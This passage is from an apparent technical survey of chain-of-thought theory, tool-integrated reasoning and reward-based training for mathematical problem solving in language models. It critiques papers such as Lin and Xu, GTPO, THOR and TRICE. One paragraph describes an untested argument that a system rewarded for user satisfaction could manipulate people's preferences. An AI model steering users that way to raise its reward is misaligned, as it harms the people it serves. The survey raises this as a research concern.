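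Written steps get around this because the model's output becomes part of its input. Suppose a problem takes forty consecutive operations and the network can do ten in one pass. If it writes down the tenth result, the bottom layer can read it at the next token, and the network can do ten more operations. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They construct a transformer that simulates a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. At each step it looks up the two earlier values that the next gate needs, computes the gate's output and writes it as a token, so a circuit with T gates takes T steps. The tokens have to carry results for this to work, which is how Li and colleagues explain why a row of dots did not help the models that Wei and colleagues prompted.

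Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of steps it may write for an input of length n.

| Written steps | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory (an amount proportional to log n) |
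| About n | At least everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The first row comes from earlier work, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results for transformers without written steps agree with it. The rows differ in substance only if TC⁰ is smaller than certain other classes. Most complexity theorists believe it is, but nobody has proved it. The constructions for the last two rows use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture.

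Li and colleagues tested the prediction on a task that should be impossible without steps, which was to combine a long series of rearrangements of five objects. They compared small transformers that wrote out the arrangement after each move with transformers that were trained on the same partial results as extra labels but could not read them back. The second group tested whether steps help only because they provide more information about the task during training. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Only the models that wrote the steps did well. On addition modulo 7, which a network can do in parallel, shallow models with the extra labels could handle inputs of reasonable length.

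These results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. A GSM8K problem takes two to eight operations, and a model with dozens of layers may have enough depth for that, so the proofs don't show that any particular benchmark problem requires written steps. They also establish only that suitable parameters exist, and training may never find them.

### Learning with and without the intermediate results

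Parity is easy to compute but hard to learn. The input is a string of d bits, and the answer is whether a secret half of the positions contains an odd or even number of 1s. If the secret positions are 1, 4, 6 and 7, the string 10110010 has 1, 1, 0 and 1 in them, so the answer is "odd". A model trained only on answers is given the string and the word "odd". A model trained on steps is also shown that positions 1 and 4 together are even, that positions 6 and 7 together are odd, and that combining the two gives odd. Computing the parity of k secret positions takes k − 1 of these two-bit operations.

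The answers alone give gradient training almost no useful signal. It improves a model through small changes that each reduce the error a little, but a guess with three of the four positions right agrees with the true answer exactly half the time, no better than chance. With 32 bits, there are about 600 million possible sets of 16 positions, whereas the first intermediate result depends on one of only 496 possible pairs of bits.

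Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, prove a version of this for recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time. If the training text includes the intermediate results, the number of training updates needed grows polynomially with d. If it doesn't, the error stays close to one half unless the number of updates grows exponentially. They also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018. At 32 bits, the model learned easily with the intermediate results but had learned nothing without them after two million updates.

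Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, extend the positive result to a one-layer transformer, which learns parity in a single update when the training text supplies the correct steps. However, they fix one component before training to compute the parity of any two bits it receives, so training only has to find which two to send.

The examples contain enough information, so the difficulty lies in the training method. Kim and Suzuki point out that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, finds the secret positions from a number of examples proportional to d. The impossibility result of Wies and colleagues applies to gradient descent on the whole dataset at once, whereas training on small random batches, the usual practice, can learn parity from specially constructed starting weights.

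The steps also reveal which positions count, which is the only unknown in the problem. Such examples have to come from a person or model that can already apply the method, such as GPT-4, which wrote much of ToRA's training set. Wies and colleagues prove that a network can learn any problem solvable in polynomial time if the training text includes enough intermediate results. They also prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can learn some of these problems without those results.

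### How many examples a longer solution needs

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) uses an abstract model to study whether longer solutions, which contain more to get right, need more training examples. In the model, a fixed rule generates one token from the text so far. The rule runs T times, and the last token is the answer. The learner knows only that the rule belongs to a given class. The VC dimension d measures how flexible that class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the rules can assign every possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs.

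To reach an error rate of ε, the learner needs at most roughly

- dT/ε examples if it sees only the answers, and
- d log T/ε examples if it sees the whole solutions,

leaving out constants and smaller terms. For solutions of 1,000 tokens, the factor T is 1,000 while log T is about 10.

The gap comes from the number of distinct inputs, N, on which the rules' behavior has to be counted. On N inputs, the rules in the class can behave in at most about (eN/d)^d distinct ways, and the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of that figure. If the solutions are visible, m examples contain mT partial texts, so N = mT. If they are hidden, the count has to include every intermediate text a rule might have produced. With two possible tokens, that is up to 2^T texts per example, so N = m2^T. Taking the logarithm gives a term in log T when the solutions are visible and a term in T when they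 are hidden.

Two papers from 2026 improve on this. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) shows that the number of examples need not depend on T when the solutions are visible, though its bound contains a constant that can be exponentially large in d. It also shows that when only the answers are visible, the number can grow at nearly any rate, from constant to proportional to T, depending on the class.

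*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) removes that constant by training several rules on random resamples of the examples and having them vote on each token. Any one rule may fail somewhere in a long solution, but at each step most of them are right. The number of rules needed grows only with log T, and 16 are enough for a solution of 1,000 tokens if the procedure may fail 5% of the time. When there are only two possible tokens, learning to write the whole solution then takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than learning to predict a single token.

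Visible solutions can also save computing time. Joshi and colleagues consider rules that multiply each of the last d bits by a weight, add up the results and output 1 if the total passes a threshold. A learner that sees the solutions can find suitable weights quickly by linear programming, but no algorithm can learn these rules from answers alone in polynomial time if certain cryptographic problems, such as inverting RSA encryption, are hard. The answers may still contain enough information to identify the rule, as with parity.

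These results assume that a single rule generated every example without error. Real training sets contain several valid solutions to the same problem, and some solutions reach the right answer through a false step. Hanneke and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic theory would allow more than one correct output. The theory therefore gives a good reason to expect visible steps to help, but it cannot predict how much they will help on GSM8K or MATH.

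### Errors over many steps

Chen and colleagues assumed in their calculation about fifty additions in a row that every step is equally likely to be right and that errors are independent. On the same assumptions, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 20-step solution correctly with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%. If code handles 12 of the steps without error, the model has 8 left, and the probability rises to 0.98⁸, or 85%.

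Independence is a strong assumption, because a model that misreads a problem may get several steps wrong at once. Wies and colleagues use a bound that doesn't require independence. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate error rates, so 20 steps at 2% each fail at most 40% of the time, and 8 steps at most 16%. If all the errors fell on the same 2% of problems, success would be 98% with or without code, as long as the remaining steps still failed on those problems. The gain from code could therefore range from zero to well over the 18 points calculated by assuming independence.

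The model also has to write the program correctly. If steps fail independently, the 12 steps that code replaces would all succeed 78% of the time (0.98¹²), so code helps only if the program is correct more often than that. When the arithmetic is easy, the program has to be much more reliable. Three steps at 99.9% accuracy all succeed 99.7% of the time, and few models write correct programs that often. This may be why tools lowered accuracy on GSM8K but raised it on MATH in Xu and colleagues' comparison.

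### Two theorems about tools

Lin and Xu set out to prove that a tool lets a model do things it otherwise could not. They start from an argument that reinforcement learning can only make a model's existing solutions more or less likely. In their first theorem, they count only solutions that a model produces with at least some small probability ε. They claim that, for some problems, a tool-using model can produce all the solutions that a text-only model can, and more.

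The tool-using model's advantage comes from a random oracle, an imaginary device that assigns a random string of m bits to each input and always returns the same string for the same input. If a solution has to contain that string, the tool-using model calls the oracle and copies the result. The text-only model has to guess, and its chance of being right is 2⁻ᵐ, or about one in a million for m = 20. Any ε between the two models' probabilities of producing the solution separates them.

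This is correct, but it has little bearing on Python. An oracle holds information that no amount of reasoning could recover, whereas a person or a model could work out by hand what a Python program computes. Lin and Xu present the oracle as an idealised version of a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, but SHA-256 is a published procedure with a fixed sequence of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's result implies that a suitable transformer could carry out any polynomial-time procedure in text if it wrote enough steps, so an interpreter changes how many steps the model has to write itself.

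The other half of the theorem, that the tool-using model loses nothing, has a gap. Lin and Xu argue that this model could always choose not to call the tool, so it could still write any text-only solution with a probability above zero, but the theorem requires a probability of at least ε. If a model used to write a certain solution 0.6% of the time and now uses code on half of its attempts, that solution may drop to 0.3% and fall below an ε of 0.5%. The argument holds for a model that keeps its text-only ability, but training on tools doesn't guarantee this. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) makes preserving that ability an explicit aim.

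The second theorem is about token use and is closer to how people use tools in practice. Lin and Xu group solutions by the algorithm they carry out and call an algorithm feasible if at least one version of it fits within a budget of B tokens. The budget covers the problem, the model's text, and the tool's input and output. A program that loops over ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, while checking the numbers one by one in prose takes many millions.

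As worded, the theorem implies that at some problem size the tool-using model has the advantage for every token budget. That can't be right, because a large enough budget has room for any finite calculation in prose. The proof fixes the budget first and then chooses a problem too large for it, which gives a weaker but sound statement for problems like the loop. At ten tokens per case, counting the n up to 999 for which n² + n is divisible by 6 would take about 10,000 tokens, which fits within the 16,384-token limit Lin and Xu set in their experiments, but counting up to 9,999 would exceed it.

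Writing out the input can also use up the token budget. Lin and Xu count only a few tokens for solving 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, since one library call does it. But the equations have a million coefficients, which must appear in the problem or the program unless a formula or a file supplies them. The tool still has an advantage for smaller systems. Fifty equations have 2,500 coefficients, which could fit in the budget, but the roughly 40,000 multiplications needed to solve them by hand could not. For searching a network of connected points, the advantage may almost disappear, because listing the connections takes as many tokens as describing the search, up to a constant factor.

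Even where the theorem holds, it concerns algorithms and not answers. One of Lin and Xu's examples asks about polygons with m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, drawn inside a circle of radius a + b. The task is to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, for which such a polygon exists. The model scales the circle to radius 1, writes x for a, and finds that the polygon exists if

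m arcsin(x/2) + n arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

has a solution between 0 and 1 other than x = 1/2. Its program then tests all 10,000 pairs and returns 940. Doing the same in prose would exceed any reasonable budget. But the left side equals nπ/6 at x = 0 and mπ/6 at x = 1, so there is a solution whenever one of the numbers is below 6 and the other above it. A short further argument rules out all other pairs, and 2 × 5 × 94 = 940. A model without tools can't afford the search, but it can still find the answer if it notices the shortcut.

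### A comparison over 256 attempts

Lin and Xu tested whether tools extend what a model can solve by sampling 256 solutions per problem from Qwen3-8B, with and without Python. They used two years of the AIME and 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved at least once, first without tools and then with them.

| Attempts | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Omni-MATH, 512 problems |
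|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.3 → 78.3 | 51.8 → 68.4 | 35.9 → 51.3 |
| 16 | 83.1 → 90.2 | 76.1 → 91.2 | 55.7 → 72.3 |
| 256 | 90.0 → 96.7 | 86.7 → 96.7 | 68.4 → 82.0 |

On Omni-MATH, about 79 problems (15.4%) were solvable only with tools and about 9 (1.8%) only without them. The tool-using model solved as many problems in 8 attempts per problem as the model without tools did in 256. The 9 problems are few enough to be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in several hundred attempts can easily miss it in a given sample.

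The two models probably did not have equal training. Lin and Xu say they trained one copy of Qwen3-8B with tools and another without, both by reinforcement learning on the same problems. But in their results over 256 attempts, they label the tool-using model "RL trained" and the other simply "Qwen3 8B". If the second is the original model, part of the gap comes from the extra training. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest this, because Qwen3-8B with an interpreter but without PruneTIR scored almost the same on the two AIME sets as Lin and Xu's model without an interpreter. The test settings may have differed, but access to Python alone seems to have added little.

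The missing training may matter less at 256 attempts than at one. Lin and Xu cite earlier findings that reinforcement learning without tools raises accuracy on the first attempt, but that the trained model can solve fewer problems than the original over many attempts. The original model might therefore have been the stronger baseline at 256 attempts, though only testing the other trained copy could settle this.

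The same doubt affects Lin and Xu's claim that tools help with abstract problems as well as computational ones. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far a standard algorithm could solve each Omni-MATH problem. The gap was widest on the most algorithmic problems, but on problems that depend mainly on insight it was still about 9 points at 256 attempts. They take this as a sign that the model uses code to explore ideas, but extra training could also produce a gain on such problems.

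*Learning to Use Tools* (2026) makes a fairer comparison on the number game Countdown, giving both models the same training budget. After reinforcement learning, the model without tools solved 50.6% of games on the first attempt and 66.6% within 16 attempts, compared with 56.6% and 74.0% for the model with tools. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the first-attempt scores were 26.4% without tools and 35.8% with them. Tools still help when training is equal, and the advantage remains at 16 attempts, though that is too few to show whether there are games the model can't solve without tools.

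## Training by reward on answers, steps and rounds

In reward-based training, or reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own solutions instead of copying examples. It can therefore practise on problems that have a known answer but no written-out steps, and it gets feedback on its own mistakes.

Much of the recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model samples a group of G solutions to one problem, and each earns a reward rᵢ, often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, give the advantage of solution i as

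Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight solutions are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If seven of the eight are correct, a correct solution has only 0.38 and the single wrong one has −2.65. Rare successes and rare failures therefore change the model most. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero.

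Every token of a solution shares the same advantage A. For each token, training looks at the ratio w between its new probability and the one it had when the model wrote the solution, and maximises the average of

min(wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A).

With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a correct solution by more than 20% doesn't increase the training objective any further, which limits how much one batch can change the model.

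Training by reward overlaps with imitation. In expert iteration, an older method, the model samples many solutions, fine-tunes on the ones with correct answers, and repeats. Each cycle is ordinary fine-tuning with answer filtering, except that the model being trained wrote the examples. The sampling in ToRA's output space shaping was close to one such cycle.

### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

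In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared outcome and process supervision on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often people found a faulty step in solutions with a correct answer.

One solver started from a model with only five worked examples in its prompt and learned by expert iteration on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate the human solutions in GSM8K. At test time, each wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% and 22.3%, but 19.8% of the first solver's correct answers came with a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. In one example, Tyrion changes his face mask twice on each of three outings a day, and the question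 is how many masks he uses every two days. The first solver gets the correct answer, 12, but multiplies six by two because "there are 2 days in a day".

Uesato and colleagues count the second solver as process-supervised because its training text contains every step. But nobody scored those steps, so the comparison is between outcome reward and imitation. To compare feedback on answers with feedback on steps, they trained two reward models, which score solutions. One learned from final answers to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end correctly. The other learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. Either model could help choose among the 96 solutions and supply the reward for further training.

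| Training of the solver | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Faulty step despite a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| Outcome reward | Answer-trained judge | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitation | Answer-trained judge | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation | Step-trained judge | 14.1 | 3.5 |
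| Reward from answer-trained judge | Answer-trained judge | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Imitation, then reward from answer-trained judge | Answer-trained judge | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then reward from step-trained judge | Step-trained judge | 12.9 | 3.8 |

In the last two rows, the step-trained judge has no advantage. The answer-trained judge had apparently learned to check steps anyway. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. The step-trained judge also began as a copy of the answer-trained one and then saw fewer than 10,000 step labels, so the two were closely related.

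The step-error figures are noisy. The 19.8% figure falls to 7.9% if both raters had to find the error and rises to 31.7% if one was enough. The range for the imitating solver is 4.8% to 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap. The kind of supervision also made no noticeable difference on prealgebra problems from MATH, where every model got 60% to 70% of the answers wrong.

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems (MATH) and about 80 times as many step labels, and this time training on step labels worked clearly better. Their step-trained judge picked a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of the 500 test problems, from up to 1,860 sampled solutions per problem. An answer-trained judge did only slightly better than a majority vote.

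The step labels trained only the judge, not the solver, so that 78.2% doesn't show that step feedback makes a model write better solutions.

The two judges had also learned from different data. The step judge learned from human labels, mainly on wrong solutions that an earlier version of it had rated highly, while the answer-trained judge learned from a much larger random sample. Lightman and colleagues removed this difference in a smaller experiment that replaced the human labellers with the large step judge. They trained small judges on identical solutions, with labels for either each step or the whole solution. The judges trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Training on the large judge's whole-solution labels also worked better than training on labels from a simple check of the final answer.

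The step-trained judge also did better on recent examinations in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics. Choosing among 100 solutions, it got 72.9% of 234 questions right, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained judge and 61.3% for the majority vote.

### Step scores and human oversight

A step score shows a person supervising a model where a solution may have gone wrong. Lightman and colleagues note that finding that place needn't take more labour than judging the whole solution, because without an answer key, anyone checking whether a solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway.

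A judge's scores can also determine which problems a solver skips. When Uesato and colleagues let the imitating solver skip the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, its error rate on the rest fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. The outcome-trained solver's error rate fell only threefold under the same rule, perhaps because its steps were a less reliable guide to its answers.

Uesato and colleagues give another argument, which they did not test. A system rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could raise its score by steering people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, a later change in their preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not encourage this steering. The problem matters less in mathematics, because bad steps usually lead to bad answers.

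These methods have limits. The people giving feedback have to understand the task, which is hard in a field such as chip design, where an outcome like power consumption is much easier to measure. The written steps may not reflect the computation inside the network. A judge can also miss mistakes. The wrong solutions that Lightman and colleagues collected for labelling were all ones that the current judge had rated highly.

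### More than one attempt at a problem

Rewards can also cover several turns, in which the model answers, is told that its answer is wrong, and tries again. Two papers from 2025 disagree about whether models need to be trained this way.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, found that ordinary single-turn reward training makes models more likely to repeat an answer when they retry a problem. When their model failed a problem five times in a row, it gave the same answer all five times in about 70% of cases. Publicly available models showed a similar tendency. In one with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of answers that differed from earlier attempts fell from 38.0% to 15.4% after reward training.

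They link this to how reward training concentrates probability on a few outputs. If a model gives answer y with probability q(y), two independent attempts agree with probability Σ q(y)². For a model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, this probability is 0.82. A model can avoid such repetition only if it takes its earlier failures into account.

Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore trained with up to five attempts and a plain request to try again after each wrong answer. A correct answer at attempt t earned γᵗ, and repeated answers brought a penalty, so the total was

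R = γᵗ − λ(1 − E/T),

where E is the number of different answers in T attempts and λ sets the size of the penalty. With γ = 0.5, success on the first attempt is worth 0.5 and success on the third only 0.125. On problems derived from MATH, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 88.5% within five attempts, compared with 79.7% after single-turn training. On GSM8K the scores were 95.3% and 93.0%.

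The largest gains outside mathematics are harder to interpret. The same model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 66.8% to 85.2%. But MMLU questions have four options, so a model that never repeats a wrong choice will find the right one by its fourth attempt, even by guessing.

In their paper on basic human feedback, Liu, Song and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with up to eight attempts and reached the opposite conclusion. The model trained on single turns did about as well over eight turns as the models trained on multiple turns. The multi-turn models did worse when they had to solve problems without feedback, though the drop was smaller when the reward shrank with each extra attempt.

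| | *A Simple "Try Again"* | *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback* |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | Derived from MATH | GSM8K |
| Feedback after a wrong answer | A request to try again | A statement that the answer is wrong or badly formatted, and a request to reflect and try again |
| Attempts allowed in tests | 5 | 8 |
| Measure for single-turn training | Independent samples, according to the description of the baseline | Independent samples and successive attempts |
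| Measure for multi-turn training | Successive attempts | Independent samples and successive attempts |

Liu, Song and colleagues criticise the earlier comparison for scoring the two models differently. Five attempts with feedback have an advantage over five independent samples, because each rejected answer narrows the possibilities. The criticism is fair if the description of the baseline is accurate, but the main results table in the "Try Again" paper labels every score as five-turn success.

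Their own measure also has a problem. They tested at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, so the eight "independent" samples should be almost identical and pass@8 is little more than single-attempt accuracy. On that reading, the two papers conflict less than they seem to. The single-turn model scored about the same with eight attempts and feedback as with effectively one attempt, as it would if it kept repeating its mistakes. The multi-turn models gave weaker first answers but made up the difference later, so they had learned to correct themselves but had become somewhat worse at the first attempt.

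The benefit of multi-turn training also depends on the problems. A 3-billion-parameter model already solves most of GSM8K, and even in the more favourable paper multi-turn training added only 2.3 points there. For a system that gets one chance to answer, neither paper gives a strong reason to abandon single-turn training. The case for multi-turn training is stronger where the problems are hard and users will ask for another attempt.

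### Learning to use tools from the final answer

When reward training includes a code interpreter, the model can discover when to run code. Two such methods, ToRL (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) and SimpleTIR (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), skip the imitation stage and apply rewards directly to a pretrained model. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared both with their own method, which rewards correct answers and properly formatted tool calls. They trained their model only on mathematics and tested it on four mathematical sets and three broader ones: GPQA, TheoremQA and WebInstruct, which covers subjects from physics to philosophy.

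| 7-billion-parameter model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | Average of the three broader sets | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, no tools | 51.9 | 1.1 | 44.7 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5, with tools | 18.0 | 0.6 | 38.7 | 19.7 |
| ToRL | 82.2 | 27.9 | 50.9 | 47.0 |
| SimpleTIR | 88.4 | 30.9 | 52.1 | 50.8 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 86.0 | 36.7 | 53.2 | 52.0 |

Before reward training, access to tools lowers the average from 27.2% to 19.7%, but afterwards the tool-using model reaches 52.0%. Malformed tool calls probably cause much of the initial drop. When Chen and colleagues started training from a base model, its score for correct formatting rose from about 0.3 to 1.0, and the number of interaction rounds grew from 1.6 to 4.

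The loss also seems to depend on which version of Qwen2.5 is used. Chen and colleagues describe the untrained model as the instruct version, which has already learned to follow instructions, but *DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists the same scores under the base version. When Ding and colleagues tested the instruct version on five mathematical sets, prompting it to use tools barely changed its average score, which was 46.8% without tools and 47.7% with them.

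The rise to 52.0% combines the effects of tools and reward training, because the comparison has no model that trained by reward without tools. *THOR* supplies one. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answer rewards raised the average over six mathematical benchmarks from 24.7% to 41.4% without tools. With tools, and after a short imitation stage, the same kind of reward brought it to 58.1%. The difference was much smaller for Qwen3-8B, a thinking model, which means that it had already learned to write long reasoning before it answers. It scored 74.9% without tools and 77.7% with them. (TRICE, another method for such models, also has a reward stage.)

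Skill with tools appears to transfer beyond mathematics, but unevenly. Chen and colleagues' model gained 13.2 points on WebInstruct but only 3.2 on GPQA, compared with the untrained model without tools. They attribute this transfer to their standard format for tool calls, two-part reward and structured prompt. Removing any one of these lowered the WebInstruct score from 73.6% to between 60.2% and 64.9%. But SimpleTIR scored 70.7% without their framework, so the three components may matter mainly in combination.

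Scores for these methods also vary with the set-up. SimpleTIR scored 50.5% on AIME 2024 in Chen and colleagues' table, but 20.8% when Ding and colleagues ran it on the instruct model in their own set-up. The "ToRL" and "ReTool" entries in *DeepTool* are different models, fine-tuned on solutions that the original systems generated.

### Rewards for single programs and rounds

When only the final answer is rewarded, a program that crashes still gets full credit if the solution recovers, and a sound first round is penalized for a mistake in the third. Several methods try to give each part of a trajectory its own reward.

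*THOR* does this for programs that fail to run. It keeps the first part of the reasoning just before the failed code and has the model write the rest and the program again several times. Versions that run without an error earn a reward. Adding this to the answer reward raised the average from 58.1% to 59.7% for the Qwen2.5-Math model and from 77.7% to 78.5% for the thinking model. The extra reward checks only that the code runs, so a count with `range(1, 999)` would pass.

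Ding and colleagues' method, GTPO, scores every round. A round with a formatting error loses 0.1, and the last round earns 1 for a correct answer. The value of round j is its own reward plus the later ones, discounted by their distance:

Rⱼ = rⱼ + γ rⱼ₊₁ + γ² rⱼ₊₂ + …

If a solution has three rounds, with a malformed tool call in the first and a correct answer in the last, the rounds' values are 0.71, 0.9 and 1 when γ = 0.9. GTPO then normalises these values across all rounds of all sampled solutions, much as GRPO does for whole solutions. A wrong solution can also receive a reward of up to 0.5 if its code resembles the code in correct solutions to the same problem.

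With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GTPO averaged 51.3% on five mathematical benchmarks, compared with 49.8% for GRPO. Ding and colleagues report this 1.5-point gain as a 3.0% improvement, which is relative. On MATH-500, however, the GTPO-trained model scored 72.8%, slightly below the 73.5% scored by the untrained model without tools.

It isn't clear that GTPO's gain comes from locating the credit, since some of it may come from a milder penalty for formatting errors. In the GRPO baseline, any formatting error reduces the reward for the entire solution to 0, so the three-round solution above would get no reward despite its correct answer. GTPO subtracts only 0.1. In a separate test on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, scoring by round raised the average from 43.9% to 46.2%, discounting lowered it to 45.3%, and partial credit for similar code raised it to 46.9%. The GRPO baseline scored 70.3% on MATH-500 in the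 main experiment and 67.1% in this one, a difference larger than most of these changes.

| Method and starting model | Benchmarks in the average | Answer reward | With rewards for programs or rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *THOR*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 6 | 58.1 | 59.7 |
| *THOR*, Qwen3-8B | 6 | 77.7 | 78.5 |
| GTPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GTPO, Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 21.2 | 23.0 |

The finer rewards add 0.8 to 1.8 points, while the answer reward raised *THOR*'s Qwen2.5-Math model by 22.4 points over its score after the imitation stage.

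*DeepTool* goes back part of the way to imitation. A stronger model writes reference trajectories, some with deliberately broken code so that the student sees how to recover. The student first imitates such trajectories. In the reward stage it receives the reference up to a given round, writes its own reasoning and code, and earns a reward for how closely its code matches the reference:

r = 2M / (|a| + |a*|),

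where M is the number of characters in the matching passages, and |a| and |a*| are the lengths of the two programs. The reasoning can take any form, but a badly formatted round earns nothing.

Textual similarity is a poor measure of whether code is correct. Suppose the reference for the divisibility problem is the one-line program that correctly counts up to 999. The faulty version with `range(1, 999)` prints 665 but scores about 0.94. The loop from the earlier program solution prints the correct answer, 666, but scores only about 0.4 because it is written differently.

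Even so, compared with imitation alone, the reward stage raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score from 70.4% to 84.7% on MATH-500 and from 38.5% to 48.8% on OlympiadBench. Its score on AMC 2023, another competition set, fell from 68.1% to 64.0%. He and colleagues did not train the same model with an ordinary answer reward, which might have done as well.

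## Teaching tool use to models that already reason at length

In the *THOR* experiments, tools helped a thinking model far less than a model without long reasoning. Part of the difference is that a thinking model already solves more problems without tools. It has also learned to do its calculations in words, and a tool helps little until that habit changes. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, from May 2026, describes the full process of changing the habit in two of Alibaba's Qwen3 thinking models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters. The researchers call the resulting models TRICE.

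### Offering Python without training

TRICE first gave the models a Python interpreter without training them further. The table shows accuracy on BeyondAIME over four attempts at each problem.

| Model | Without Python | With Python | Calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3 | 50.3 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0 | 58.0 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51.3 | 39.5 | 1.38 |

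The larger thinking model lost eight points while running almost no code, so faulty programs can't be the cause. Merely offering it a tool apparently disturbed its reasoning. The smaller model's four-point drop could be chance. The researchers present this as a weakness of thinking models that ordinary instruct models don't share, but the instruct model in their table lost the most. *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (2026) similarly reports that simply enabling tool calls did not consistently help visual reasoning.

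When a thinking model does run code, it may run it too late. One problem is to count the necklaces of 16 red and blue beads in which no three neighbouring beads have the same colour, treating rotations and reflections as the same necklace. By Burnside's lemma, the answer is the average, over the 32 rotations and reflections, of the number of colourings each leaves unchanged. Qwen3-30B-Thinking worked this out by hand and got 2420/32, or 75.625, which can't be right because it isn't a whole number. It then wrote a single program that used the same wrong assumptions and rounded the result down to 75.

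TRICE-30B used the same theorem but had Python count the unchanged colourings. There were 2,272 over all rotations and 544 over all reflections, which gives 2816/32 = 88. It then listed all 2,206 valid colourings, grouped them directly, and again got 88. This fits the results of *TIDE-Bench* (2026), a test of tool use, which found that running code helps in mathematics only if the model has first formalised the problem correctly.

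*CoRT* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that thinking models calculated in prose before turning to code and often recalculated Python's results by hand. Adding one sentence about using Python at the start of the reasoning raised the share of solutions with code from 50% to 90%. But after a 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 800 solutions of this kind, 68% of its programs still only checked something it had already worked out.

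Li and colleagues then guided 30 solutions more carefully, inserting a sentence by hand to redirect the model wherever it began a tedious calculation or started to recheck Python's arithmetic. Fine-tuning on these 30 examples shortened solutions by about 30% and left average accuracy over five tests almost unchanged (77.8%, compared with 77.5% for the original model without tools). Another round of fine-tuning, on the model's own filtered solutions, raised accuracy to 81.3%. The 800 less carefully guided solutions had given 81.8%, so the manual edits mainly reduced token use.

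### Choosing what to imitate

TRICE learned from a much larger set of examples, and its developers compared two possible teachers, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2.7. Both solve 99.2% of AIME 2025 with Python. The programs from gpt-oss average 137 tokens and reuse variables from earlier programs, as MathCoder's do. MiniMax's programs average 325 tokens and tend to repeat definitions, and it writes no programs for a third of the problems.

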